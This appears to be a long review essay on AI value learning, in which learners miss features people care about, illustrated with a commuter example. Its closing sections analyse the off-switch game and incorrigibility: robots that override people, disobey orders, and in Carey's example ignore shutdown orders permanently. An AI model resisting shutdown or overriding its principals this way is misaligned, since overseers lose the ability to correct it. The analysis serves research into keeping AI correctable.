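Repeated choices can also show how much of a model's error better use of the recorded features could remove. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, distinguish two sources of error. A model may miss a pattern in the features that researchers have recorded, or those features may not contain enough information. They define completeness as

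completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_naive is the average error of a simple rule such as guessing at random, E_model is the theory's error, and E_best is the lowest error that any rule could achieve using the same features. A lookup table provides an estimate of E_best by grouping all the cases with identical recorded features and predicting the typical response in each group. The table needs many observations for each combination of features, so the method suits experiments in which many people face the same choices.

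In one dataset, 179 students in Zurich gave 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries. Each valuation was the lowest certain payment the student would prefer to the lottery. The table shows how well several rules predicted the students' answers.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery's average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
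| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory, which accounts for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains, still has a large error. But no other formula based only on the prizes and probabilities could do much better. Different students value the same lottery differently, so a rule based only on the lottery can't match all of their valuations. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest adding information about the students, such as their answers about other lotteries.

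They reach the opposite conclusion about a task in which people try to imitate random coin flips. The best model they tested for predicting someone's eighth flip from the first seven was only 24% complete. Researchers could improve their predictions considerably without recording anything new, because the first seven flips contain patterns the model misses.

High completeness with a large error is therefore a reason to look for new features, but it doesn't prove that any exist, since the lookup table's remaining error can come from both real randomness and whatever wasn't recorded. The commuter's time-only model is 100% complete, because every morning has the same recorded features and no rule can do better than giving the longer route a 20% probability every time. The careless commuter's model would also be 100% complete.

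Recording the weekday lowers the time-only model's completeness to 42%. The squared error is 0.25 for a rule that always predicts 50%, 0.16 for the time-only model, and 0.0375 for a lookup table with separate rates for Tuesdays and other days, so the model achieves 0.09 of the table's 0.2125 reduction in error. Her behaviour and the model are the same as before, but the model is now compared with a table that includes the weekday.

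A model can also score highly because it can fit anything. The rule that lists each of the commuter's 50 mornings by date is complete but useless. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) argues that a good model should also exclude patterns that do not occur. It proposes a measure called restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains is based on how well the model can fit artificial datasets. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) addresses a similar concern within the completeness measure by giving a theory a lower score if many of its possible settings predict badly.

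### Testing for knowledge beyond the record

When the outcome is known, researchers can test whether a person's decisions contain information that the recorded features lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test and applies it to emergency-room doctors. The test can find useful knowledge even in people who make worse predictions than an algorithm.

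The doctors had to decide whether to admit or discharge patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The data cover 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. A standard risk tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts about a patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, and a doctor can ask about them.

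Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or returned to hospital within 30 days of an initial discharge. They counted a discharge as correct if none of these happened. By this standard, the doctors were right for 55% of patients. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60%. It caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99%. With a cut-off of 7, the rule was right for 79% of patients but caught only 73% of those who needed admission.

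The test for extra knowledge works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are as similar as possible on the nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping their decisions within a pair of patients identical on all nine should remove errors as often as it adds them. The researchers found 1,000 such pairs. In most of them, a swap would not have changed the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had no extra information, each of those 44 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way,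 and the chance of a split this favourable to the doctors would be less than one in ten billion.

The doctors could often tell apart patients who were identical on the nine facts used in the score, which no algorithm using only those facts could have done. The test can't show what the doctors noticed. It might have been a patient's use of blood thinners, something a patient said, or a fact elsewhere in the hospital's records.

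It also assumes that the doctors' decisions do not affect the outcome. Admission could change a patient's outcome, for example by making treatment more likely. The researchers argue that this is a smaller problem here because a different specialist usually decides on treatment and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), asks when human judgment can improve the predictions of any algorithm. It treats that as a better guide to automation than whether people beat a particular algorithm on average.

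The test would not help the time-only learner, because travel time is the only outcome in the commuter's log and her choices contain no extra information about it. To detect what she knows, someone would have to record whether her friend was at home each morning, and anyone who thought to record that would already have found the missing consideration.

### Features that vary too much

More recent work on robots looks for problems in individual features instead of the whole explanation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) starts from the observation that people cannot attend to everything while they demonstrate a task. Someone carrying a cup may keep it upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. Across several demonstrations, the cup's angle will hardly vary, while its distance from the laptop will vary widely.

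They give each feature its own rationality parameter. The probability of a path τ is then

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she acts on it. As with the commuter's minutes, the two parameters appear only as a product. If the distance from the laptop varies widely, she may not care about it (θᵢ near zero), or she may care but have paid it little attention (βᵢ near zero).

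To find features that the person may have neglected, the robot simulates demonstrations by people who attend to a given feature and by people who ignore it. It compares how much the feature normally varies in each case with how much it varies in the person's demonstrations, and finds the most probable set of neglected features. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. In simulations, this usually recovered the person's goals faster than asking about features at random.

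In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and those that followed a display of the robot's current behaviour worsened it by 0.016. However, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. The study therefore tested the value of a correct explanation, not the robot's ability to detect the problem.

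Because the explanation named a feature, the robot also weighted people's demonstrations on the assumption that they had concentrated on that feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three kinds of demonstration, the differences between the kinds were no longer statistically significant. The benefit may therefore have come more from knowing what people were attending to than from better demonstrations.

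*Asking Smarter Questions*, published by Merker and colleagues in October, uses the same diagnosis to choose a robot's questions. The robot shows the person two possible paths and asks which is better. Before asking, it keeps what it has learned about the features the demonstrations covered well and discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, so the most informative questions are about the neglected features. In simulations, this method did 13% better on average than a standard method after five questions, and up to 30.8% better in one setting.

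A study with 12 more people also found a clear improvement, but the researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis. In their simulations, where the robot made its own diagnosis, it sometimes classified a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded good information and had to ask more questions to recover it.

Both methods begin with a list of candidate features, and a language model removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. Under the May paper's instructions, the model should keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly cause a clearly bad result, and leave out doubtful ones. This spares people pointless questions about a fork on the table. But someone whose grandmother made the bowl beside it might care a lot about keeping the robot's arm away, and the filter would probably remove that feature before the robot looked at how that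 person moved. The October method goes further and starts with the belief that the weight of such a feature is close to zero.

Neither method can flag a consideration that was never on the list. A robot driver with travel time as its only candidate could notice that the commuter's trips vary between 10 and 15 minutes, and tell her that it is uncertain how to handle travel time. If she then concentrated on travel time as requested, she would take the direct route every day, including Tuesdays. The robot would give these trips more weight than her earlier ones and conclude, more confidently than before, that she wants to get to work as quickly as possible.

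## Adding considerations the model did not start with

The robot driver could tell the commuter only about features its designers had listed in advance. A system that uses open-world inference, also called open-universe inference, can add to its list of possibilities while in use.

Earlier work applied the idea to physical objects. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2013 model by Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues for agents that don't know how many objects they will meet. The designer specifies only what objects are like in general. For example, a shopping agent is told that every product has a description and is either in stock or not, and it estimates how many products the shop has and what they are. A route planner of this kind could discover a street missing from its map, but it would still judge the street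 by travel time because it has no way to add to its goal.

### Goals that can change during a conversation

Ma and colleagues extend the idea to goals. They start from the assistance game, a model in which a person knows her own preferences and a robot has to infer them from what she says and does. In the usual version, a single variable θ describes her preferences. It never changes, and its value comes from a set that the designer has listed. An Open-Universe Assistance Game replaces θ with a set

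{θₜ¹, θₜ², θₜ³, …}

where t is the current moment. Both the number of preferences in the set and their content can change from one moment to the next. In the paper, each preference is a goal written in ordinary language. Someone planning a cake may begin by asking for cake ingredients, then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and mention that she wants no dairy only after the agent asks a question. The agent removes each goal once it has met it.

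The commuter could add "see my friend on Tuesdays" in the same way. But the reward in the paper is the number of active goals the agent satisfies, so every goal counts equally. If her other goal is "get to work quickly", each route satisfies one goal on a Tuesday, so the routes tie. To choose correctly, the planner would need to include that she would accept eight extra minutes of travel for the visit and that the detour adds five. The general definition allows goals to be weighted, but the planner would still have to estimate the weights.

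Nobody can calculate exact probabilities over every goal that a sentence could express. Ma and colleagues therefore offer an approximate method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), and don't claim that it is optimal or that it will converge on the right answer. It relies on language models throughout:

1. After each exchange, a model proposes new sets of goals, based on that exchange and the existing sets. These can include goals that the person has implied but not stated.
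2. The method ranks the sets and removes those that seem unlikely or no longer relevant.
3. A model chooses the next action, using the likely sets and the conversation so far. It can also see which sets are still in doubt, and ask about them.

GOOD can rank the sets by simply asking a model for the most likely one, or it can hold a tournament. In the tournament, a model compares two sets at a time and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two points for a win, and the loser gets two points for a loss. If a set has w points for wins and l points for losses, GOOD estimates its true win rate as

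(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

In the main experiments, the agent could act on a set if this estimate was at least 85% and its variance was at most 0.02. Three wins and no losses give an estimate of 7/8, or 87.5%, which is enough. A set with one loss needs eight wins to qualify.

A tournament normally produces a winner even if every entrant is wrong, much as the time-only learner always finds a best-fitting β. GOOD partly guards against this by counting a loss for both sets in a pair if the model rates both as unlikely. All the sets can then fail, and the agent can go back to asking questions. This partly replaces a catch-all hypothesis without requiring a probability for "something else", but it works only if the model detects that neither set fits.

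Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the list of candidates contained four rewordings of each of the five answers, so it always included the right answer. In the other, the system generated ten candidates for each question.

| Method | Accuracy when the list includes the right answer | Accuracy when the system writes the list |
|---|---|---|
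| Comparing candidates in pairs | 100% | 33.3% |
| Asking a model for the most likely candidate | 58.9–63.3% | 32.2–34.4% |
| Asking a model for the probability of each candidate | 55.6–61.1% | 26.7–33.3% |
| Asking a model to answer the question directly | Not tested | 36.7% |

Comparing candidates in pairs worked perfectly when the right answer was on the list, but it had no clear advantage when the system had to write the list itself, probably because the right answer was often missing from the ten candidates. The test questions had known answers, so the results don't measure how often a model would fail to think of a person's reason for a detour. But they suggest that better ranking is of little use without a good source of candidates.

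The full experiments compared GOOD with two agents that keep no list of goals, one working from the whole conversation and the other from a summary of it. The tasks were grocery shopping, handling objects in a simulated home, and writing or repairing Python code. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both other agents on a task score out of ten, at a slightly higher cost per round. The differences were larger in the household and coding tasks than in shopping, where many different baskets could satisfy the same customer.

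This standard favours GOOD, because GOOD had seven configurations and each rival had only one. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but it was almost certain to win on that measure because the scoring rules penalised any agent that displayed no goals.

A small language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated each user in these tasks from a written profile, and other language models scored the results. Ma and colleagues also had human raters score part of the shopping and household tests. The human scores for the agents' actions correlated closely with the automatic judge's, at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for household tasks.

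The profiles include a shopper who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake, another who chooses dinner by tarot cards, and a householder who feels most at home in a creative mess. Each profile describes the person's tastes in words, and most describe someone who enjoys casual conversation. The tests therefore show that an agent can add goals that a user is ready to mention. No profile describes someone like the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts, or a Balinese farmer who follows a good timetable without knowing why it has 14 groups.

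### Building a model for each question

Other systems use a language model to add variables to an explicit probability model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe one that answers questions about what the people in a story believe or want. It starts with the smallest model that might answer the question and gives that model a score:

U = −H − α|M|

AutoToM scores a model by U = −H − α|M|, where H is the entropy of the answer (how uncertain it is), |M| is the number of hidden mental variables in the model, and α is a small penalty for each one. If U is below a threshold, AutoToM adds the variable that raises U most. If no variable raises U enough, it looks one step further back in the story.

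In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model includes what she has observed and what she believes, but not what she does, and it gives a 50% chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. H is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so U is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal, which suggest that she thinks the roses are fresh, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged.

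AutoToM averaged 80.93% accuracy over five sets of test questions, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses for its calculations. Models that the researchers specified by hand did only slightly better, at 82.68%.

AutoToM expands a model when its answer is uncertain, even if the model explains the person's behaviour well, and it can leave a bad model unchanged if its answer is confident. With two possible answers and a penalty of 0.04, AutoToM accepts any model that gives one answer a probability above about 64%. After 50 trips, for example, the time-only learner gave a 20% rate of longer trips about nine times the probability of a 10% rate. AutoToM would accept that answer and add nothing, although both rates are wrong.

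AutoToM can also add only certain kinds of variable: goals, beliefs, observations and, when people reason about each other, one person's view of another's mind. But a language model suggests the possible values of each variable, so these aren't limited to a fixed list. For example, the language model could suggest "she wants to see her friend" as a possible goal for the commuter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to identify relevant variables.

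Wong, Collins and colleagues go further in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025). They build a new model for each situation, even when an earlier one worked well. A language model translates the facts and questions into code, writes down background knowledge that seems relevant, and sketches which things depend on which. It then turns all this into a short program that calculates probabilities.

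The researchers compared the system with people who read about sports contests and judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win next. In the last of three experiments, 20 people contributed new facts that would change their predictions, and another 20 judged the contests with these facts included. One contributor wrote that an athlete had just taken an energy drink, and another that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle during a tug-of-war. The system added a variable for each to its programs, where the drink multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 and the injury by 0.7.

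Its judgments in this experiment were much closer to people's than those of the same language model used alone. The researchers could not use their own hand-written models of the sports, because those models had no variables for drinks or injuries. People's answers were generally consistent with each other, as if they had built a small model of the contest that included the new fact and reasoned from it fairly well.

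On its own, the language model tended to give surprising results too much weight. After a fast runner lost once to a slower one, it sometimes rated the slower runner as faster, despite all the other evidence. A value learner with the same tendency might invent a reason for each of the commuter's two ordinary slips.

A language model scores the background knowledge for relevance, and the system then accepts the first program that runs and gives an answer, without checking it against anyone's behaviour. A program for the commuter that left out her friend would still run. In the experiment, somebody had always mentioned the new fact, so the system had to make sense of it but not discover it.

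### Finding unlisted features in preference data

Researchers can sometimes find a consideration that nobody has mentioned, as long as it leaves a consistent pattern in the data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searches for such patterns in pairs of chatbot responses that people have compared. Earlier researchers usually chose features in advance, such as politeness or humour, and measured whether people liked them.

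The method first converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a simple neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from a small number of features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four for an average pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is prominent and describes what the feature seems to represent, such as the use of emojis. Finally, a statistical model estimates how each feature affects people's choices, after allowing for the length of the responses.

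The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how much a feature changes the share of comparisons that a response wins.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
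| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |

Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. A language model compared these explanations with the features and matched 60.4% of them to at least one feature that the method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features that were not active in the pair. The method was not given the explanations, so this is good evidence that it can recover reasons that raters would recognise.

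The results can also expose conflicts between datasets that a developer would want to know about before mixing them. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused unethical requests, while LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena, which improved performance on a safety test by 37% without reducing overall performance. The features helped them find these examples, but they had to decide for themselves that a model should not learn from those votes.

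The method can discover a feature only if the two responses in a pair differ on it. If both responses always reflect secular values, or both always reflect traditional ones, no number of votes will show which values people prefer. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave participants the same instructions for starting a conversation but got their responses in different ways. PRISM collected responses from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed much more in content.

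The features also describe the responses, not the people who read them. Movva and colleagues found that they could improve predictions by estimating separate weights for each rater from a few examples. These weights could show that one rater prefers plain explanations, but not that she is new to physics. Similarly, if the commuter compared written descriptions of routes, the method might show that she prefers those that mention a certain street. It couldn't show that the street matters only when her friend is at home, unless the descriptions included that too.

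### Learning concepts and values together

A new feature may also fail to match the way the person divides up the world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that what people value, and even what they are able to value, depends on the concepts they are using at the time. A learner that overlooks this can be systematically wrong about their values, so the paper proposes inferring concepts and values together. By Bayes' rule, that means calculating

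P(C, w | choices) ∝ P(choices | C, w) · P(w | C) · P(C)

where C is a set of concepts that the person might be using and w is the weight she gives to each.

For the commuter, suppose that one candidate set contains only travel time and another also distinguishes Tuesdays. The first set gives her a single rate of longer trips, while the second gives her one rate for Tuesdays and another for other days. If the learner considers every rate from zero to 100% equally likely beforehand, the 50 trips are about 2.9 million times as probable under the set with Tuesdays. This is less than the ratio of 26 million to one between the best-fitting versions of the two models, because a set with more concepts spreads its probability over more possible records. A learner that initially gave the set with Tuesdays a one in 1,000 chance would still end up favouring it by about 2,900 to one.

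People seem to reason in a similar way. In an experiment, Rane and colleagues found that people who watched someone act on purpose took into account which concepts that person was using, as the joint model predicts.

Joint inference can also help when the learner's concepts are finer than the person's. Someone who can't tell two wines apart may happen to buy the same one three times. A learner that can tell them apart, and assumes that she can too, will conclude that she has a favourite. If it also considers that she might think of both as "red wine", it can attribute the purchases to chance. In every case, though, the learner chooses among candidate sets of concepts that something else has to supply.

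One possible source is what the learner already knows about the person's other values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about far more than their actions ever show. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one, and he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin feels the same. He can predict this because people want many things for the sake of something else, such as their health. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

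V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference it makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ.

This works well for missing causes. One example is the commuter whose car battery goes flat unless she takes a longer drive once a week. If a flat battery would delay her by 60 minutes, and the chance of one is 20% in a week without the longer drive and zero in a week with it, the drive saves her an expected 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. That is more than the five extra minutes it takes. A planner that already represented her desire for a working car could learn this fact about batteries and predict the weekly longer drive before observing one.

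The calculation can't supply a good that the person values for its own sake. If the planner's model leaves out company, the planner won't find any causal link between the friend's house and something the commuter wants. A designer could include company in a standard list of human goods because nearly everyone values it, but such a list would be much less likely to include a farmer's devotion to the Goddess of the Lake.

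### Do language models end the problem?

Language models have words for almost anything a person could care about, including friends, fragility and water temples. One could therefore argue that a value learner built on a language model is not missing any considerations.

This is nearly right by the strict definition of a representational gap. If a learner can describe a situation with any English sentence, it can distinguish a Tuesday when the friend is at home from one when she is away. But a concept is useful only if it helps the learner make predictions. The learner whose only rule for the commuter's route was a list of past dates had no gap either, and it could not predict the following week's routes.

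Wong and colleagues ran into this difference. Their language model could read a comment such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4", but the programs it wrote often failed to separate the matches before the injury from those after it. The programs began to separate them only after the researchers added an example of how to represent events in order. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024, and current systems may no longer make this mistake. The researchers expected that larger or specially trained models might avoid some of these problems.

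Even a learner that can use a concept has to generate it at the right time. The multiple-choice test of GOOD is the most direct evidence that this is hard. GOOD could always pick out the right answer from the choices, but it often seems not to have included that answer in its own list. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language models made confident assumptions early in a conversation and failed to recover from them, and a 2026 study in which coding agents had mistaken or unstable representations of their partners' plans. Merker and colleagues' language-model filter would probably exclude a grandmother's bowl from consideration before the robot had watched anyone move around it. However, Ma and colleagues report that GOOD can propose relevant goals that the simulated user has not stated.

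A language model can also propose too many reasons. It could suggest that someone might drive a longer way to work on Tuesdays because of a friend, a bakery, a choir practice, a child to drop at school, cheap petrol, a gym, an elderly parent or a market. If the learner gives these eight reasons equal probability and each predicts the same trips, they will remain equally probable however many trips it observes. The learner can infer that something about Tuesdays matters to the driver, but not what it is.

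This is still much better than the time-only learner. A planner with eight possible reasons would stop treating her as careless and would take the longer route on an ordinary Tuesday, whichever reason was true. It would go wrong when the reasons implied different routes, for example if the friend went away for a month but the bakery stayed open. It would at least be uncertain then, whereas a planner with no suitable hypothesis would be confident and wrong.

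The learner also has to connect the word with something it can observe. A language model can supply the fact that glass breaks more easily than steel, but this won't help a robot whose sensors can't tell a glass cup from a steel one. Similarly, a route planner that receives only a location and the time may have "her friend is at home" in its model but can't tell whether it is true this morning.

Most of these experiments avoid the difficulty by supplying the relevant facts as text. GOOD's household agent receives a list of object names, and Ma and colleagues leave images to future work. Some of AutoToM's tests include visual material, but another system converts it to text first. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their datasets, partly because embeddings of a response are unlikely to show whether it is correct. If raters prefer an answer because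 it is correct, a search through those embeddings would probably miss that reason.

Finally, the learner and the person can use the same word for different things. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Two of the simulated householders in GOOD's tests want help arranging their desks. One wants the laptop, pens and books in neat places, and the other wants everything spread out within reach. An agent could correctly infer that both want "a well-arranged desk", but it would then have to learn from each what that looks like.

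## What an assistant should do when it suspects a gap

Learning what "a well-arranged desk" means to someone takes time, and the assistant has to act in the meantime. Suppose that the time-only planner now drives the commuter's car. It heads for the direct route every morning, and on ten of 50 mornings she tells it to take the longer one. It can respond in four ways:

- **Treat it as noise.** The planner takes the direct route anyway, and counts her instruction as unreliable evidence about how much she minds the minutes.
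- **Ignore it.** The planner takes the direct route and leaves its estimates as they were.
- **Ask.** The planner checks whether she means it, and does what she answers.
- **Defer.** The planner takes the longer route.

The table shows how many minutes two commuters lose over the 50 mornings under each response, compared with taking their best routes every day. They are the commuter who visits a friend on Tuesdays and the careless commuter, who asks for the longer route by mistake. Both give the same number of instructions. Each question takes 12 seconds.

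| Response | Cost if she visits a friend | Cost if she is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as noise | 30 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 30 | 0 |
| Ask | 5 | 2 |
| Defer | 8 | 50 |

If she answers truthfully, asking has the lowest expected loss unless the chance of a gap is below about 7%. But the planner can't consider that chance while time is the only reason its model can represent.

The first two responses lead to the same route, but the planner learns different things from them. Suppose five minutes are worth £2 to her. A planner that assumes the right β and treats the detours as evidence would value five minutes at about 76p. It would then refuse a £1 toll to save that time, even though she would gladly pay it on the way to the dentist.

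Ignoring her avoids that mistake, much as ignoring unexplained pushes helped the robot arm in the study by Bobu and colleagues. But if there is no gap and she now cares less about the minutes, a planner that ignores her will never detect the change.

### How a gap undermines deference

Treating a person's choices as noise also makes her look less reliable, and a planner may use its estimate of her reliability to decide whether to let her overrule it.

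*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain whether a planned action is good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones.

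The answer can change if she makes mistakes. Suppose that the action is worth +1 to her with probability q and −1 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. She judges correctly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. The expected values are

acting at once: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

deferring: qp − (1 − q)(1 − p) = p + q − 1

In the second line, qp is the chance that the action is good and she allows it, and (1 − q)(1 − p) is the chance that it is bad and she allows it by mistake. The difference between the two values is p − q, so deferring beats acting when p exceeds q. (If q is below one half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and deferring is better when p exceeds 1 − q.)

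Let q be 0.85, and let the planner estimate p from the commuter's 50 trips.

| How the planner reads the trips | p | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten longer trips were errors | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The nine Tuesday visits were sound | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The planner overrides her in the first case and defers in the second, although she behaves identically in both. It doesn't have to know her reason to reach the right decision. If it gave the second reading even a 31% chance, its average estimate of p would reach 0.85, and any higher chance would make it defer.

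Her record of choosing routes may not show how reliable her vetoes are. She might choose a route half asleep but think carefully before she stops a car, or she might veto a safe manoeuvre because it alarms her. The Boltzmann model also makes her reliability depend on the stakes. With the time-only estimate of β, the planner calculates that she will be right 80% of the time when five minutes are at stake and 99.6% of the time when 20 minutes are. It would therefore defer to her when it calculates that the stakes are high, but it measures all stakes in minutes, and a Tuesday visit never involves more than five.

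A planner that considers only travel time would set q higher than the example does. It would rate the direct route better every morning, so its q would be close to 1, and even a p of 0.96 would not be enough. The direct route is actually best on 40 of the 50 mornings, so the true q is 0.80. The gap makes the planner underestimate her and overestimate its own plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. The time-only planner treats an adult who knows where she is going the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off when it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

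*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that guarantee a learner of this kind will obey a request to shut down. One is that the learner knows what the person has observed. This condition fails whenever the commuter's friend sends her a message that the planner can't see. The planner might still obey her, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### Obedience with the wrong features

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that learns from the orders it receives. At each step, a person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or takes the action that ranks highest under its estimate of her preferences. If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and strictly better if she sometimes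 makes mistakes.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots missing some features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra features were more obedient than a robot with the correct list, and eventually performed as well as possible. This is probably because extra features give a robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it dismisses fewer orders as mistakes. The researchers advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

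This advice may be less safe in practice than the simulations suggest, because the simulated features took random, unrelated values. In real data, a superfluous feature can correlate with a missing one, as the rain did in the case of the friend who worked outdoors. The planner would then obey the commuter on wet Tuesdays because it wrongly attributed the commuter's choice to the rain.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features:

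1. For an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, the robot always obeys.
2. For each order, it looks for the weights that best explain that order alone, and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action.
3. If this fails for more than a small share of the orders, the robot's features are probably inadequate, and it goes on obeying permanently.

Robots that used this check did better than robots that did not when features were missing from their list, and just as well when the list was complete. However, the commuter's planner would pass the check, because it looks at each order separately. An order for the direct route fits someone who dislikes time in the car, and an order for the longer route fits someone who enjoys it.

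It would work better if she had three routes, of 10, 12 and 15 minutes, and her friend lived on the 12-minute one. The middle route isn't the best under any weight on travel time, so every order for it would fail. About two of the ten orders in two working weeks would be for the friend's route, so the planner would learn that it should defer.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a worse failure, in which the robot's model fails to distinguish two actions rather than two situations. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) Suppose a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as one. The robot predicts this single "action" correctly every time, so it passes the check despite the gap. It then takes over and performs the worse action. If the better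 action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey's main example shows why uncertainty about the goal does not guarantee that a robot accepts correction. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ but can learn about it from the person's orders. In 10% of games, however, a programming error makes the robot calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The result is 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the robot could learn about θ would lead it to choose the safe action.

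In 5% of games, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5 per game, and the other games can't make up for it because none yields more than 2. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, since it still expects to gain by continuing.

The worked example involves an error in the reward function, but Carey notes that, with a trivial change, a wrong prior (wrong starting probabilities) could cause the same problem. The time-only planner has such a prior. If it starts out certain that only time could matter on the longer route, q is 1, and p cannot exceed q however reliable the person is. The planner may still be uncertain about how much she minds each minute, but no answer to that would make it defer.

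Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown orders even if the rest of the system is wrong. In the example, building in obedience to the off switch raises the average result to 0.9. This protection can also fail if the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works.

### The cost of deferring to people who err

A module like Carey's obeys people even when they are wrong. If the assistant defers, the careless commuter loses 50 minutes over ten weeks. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model can eventually gain more by disobeying a less reliable person. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled.

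Designers can't avoid this problem by making the robot doubt itself more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants will defer more often but be less useful. The loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions available, because the robot also gets worse at choosing which one to propose.

This is a strong objection to blind obedience in general, but it is weaker when the person, unlike those judges, is pursuing her own goal. The planner can also guard against mistakes by telling her that the longer route takes five minutes more, then driving whichever way she says. This works even if the planner has no concept of friendship, because a commuter who chose the route carelessly would notice her slip, while one going to her friend's house would carry on.

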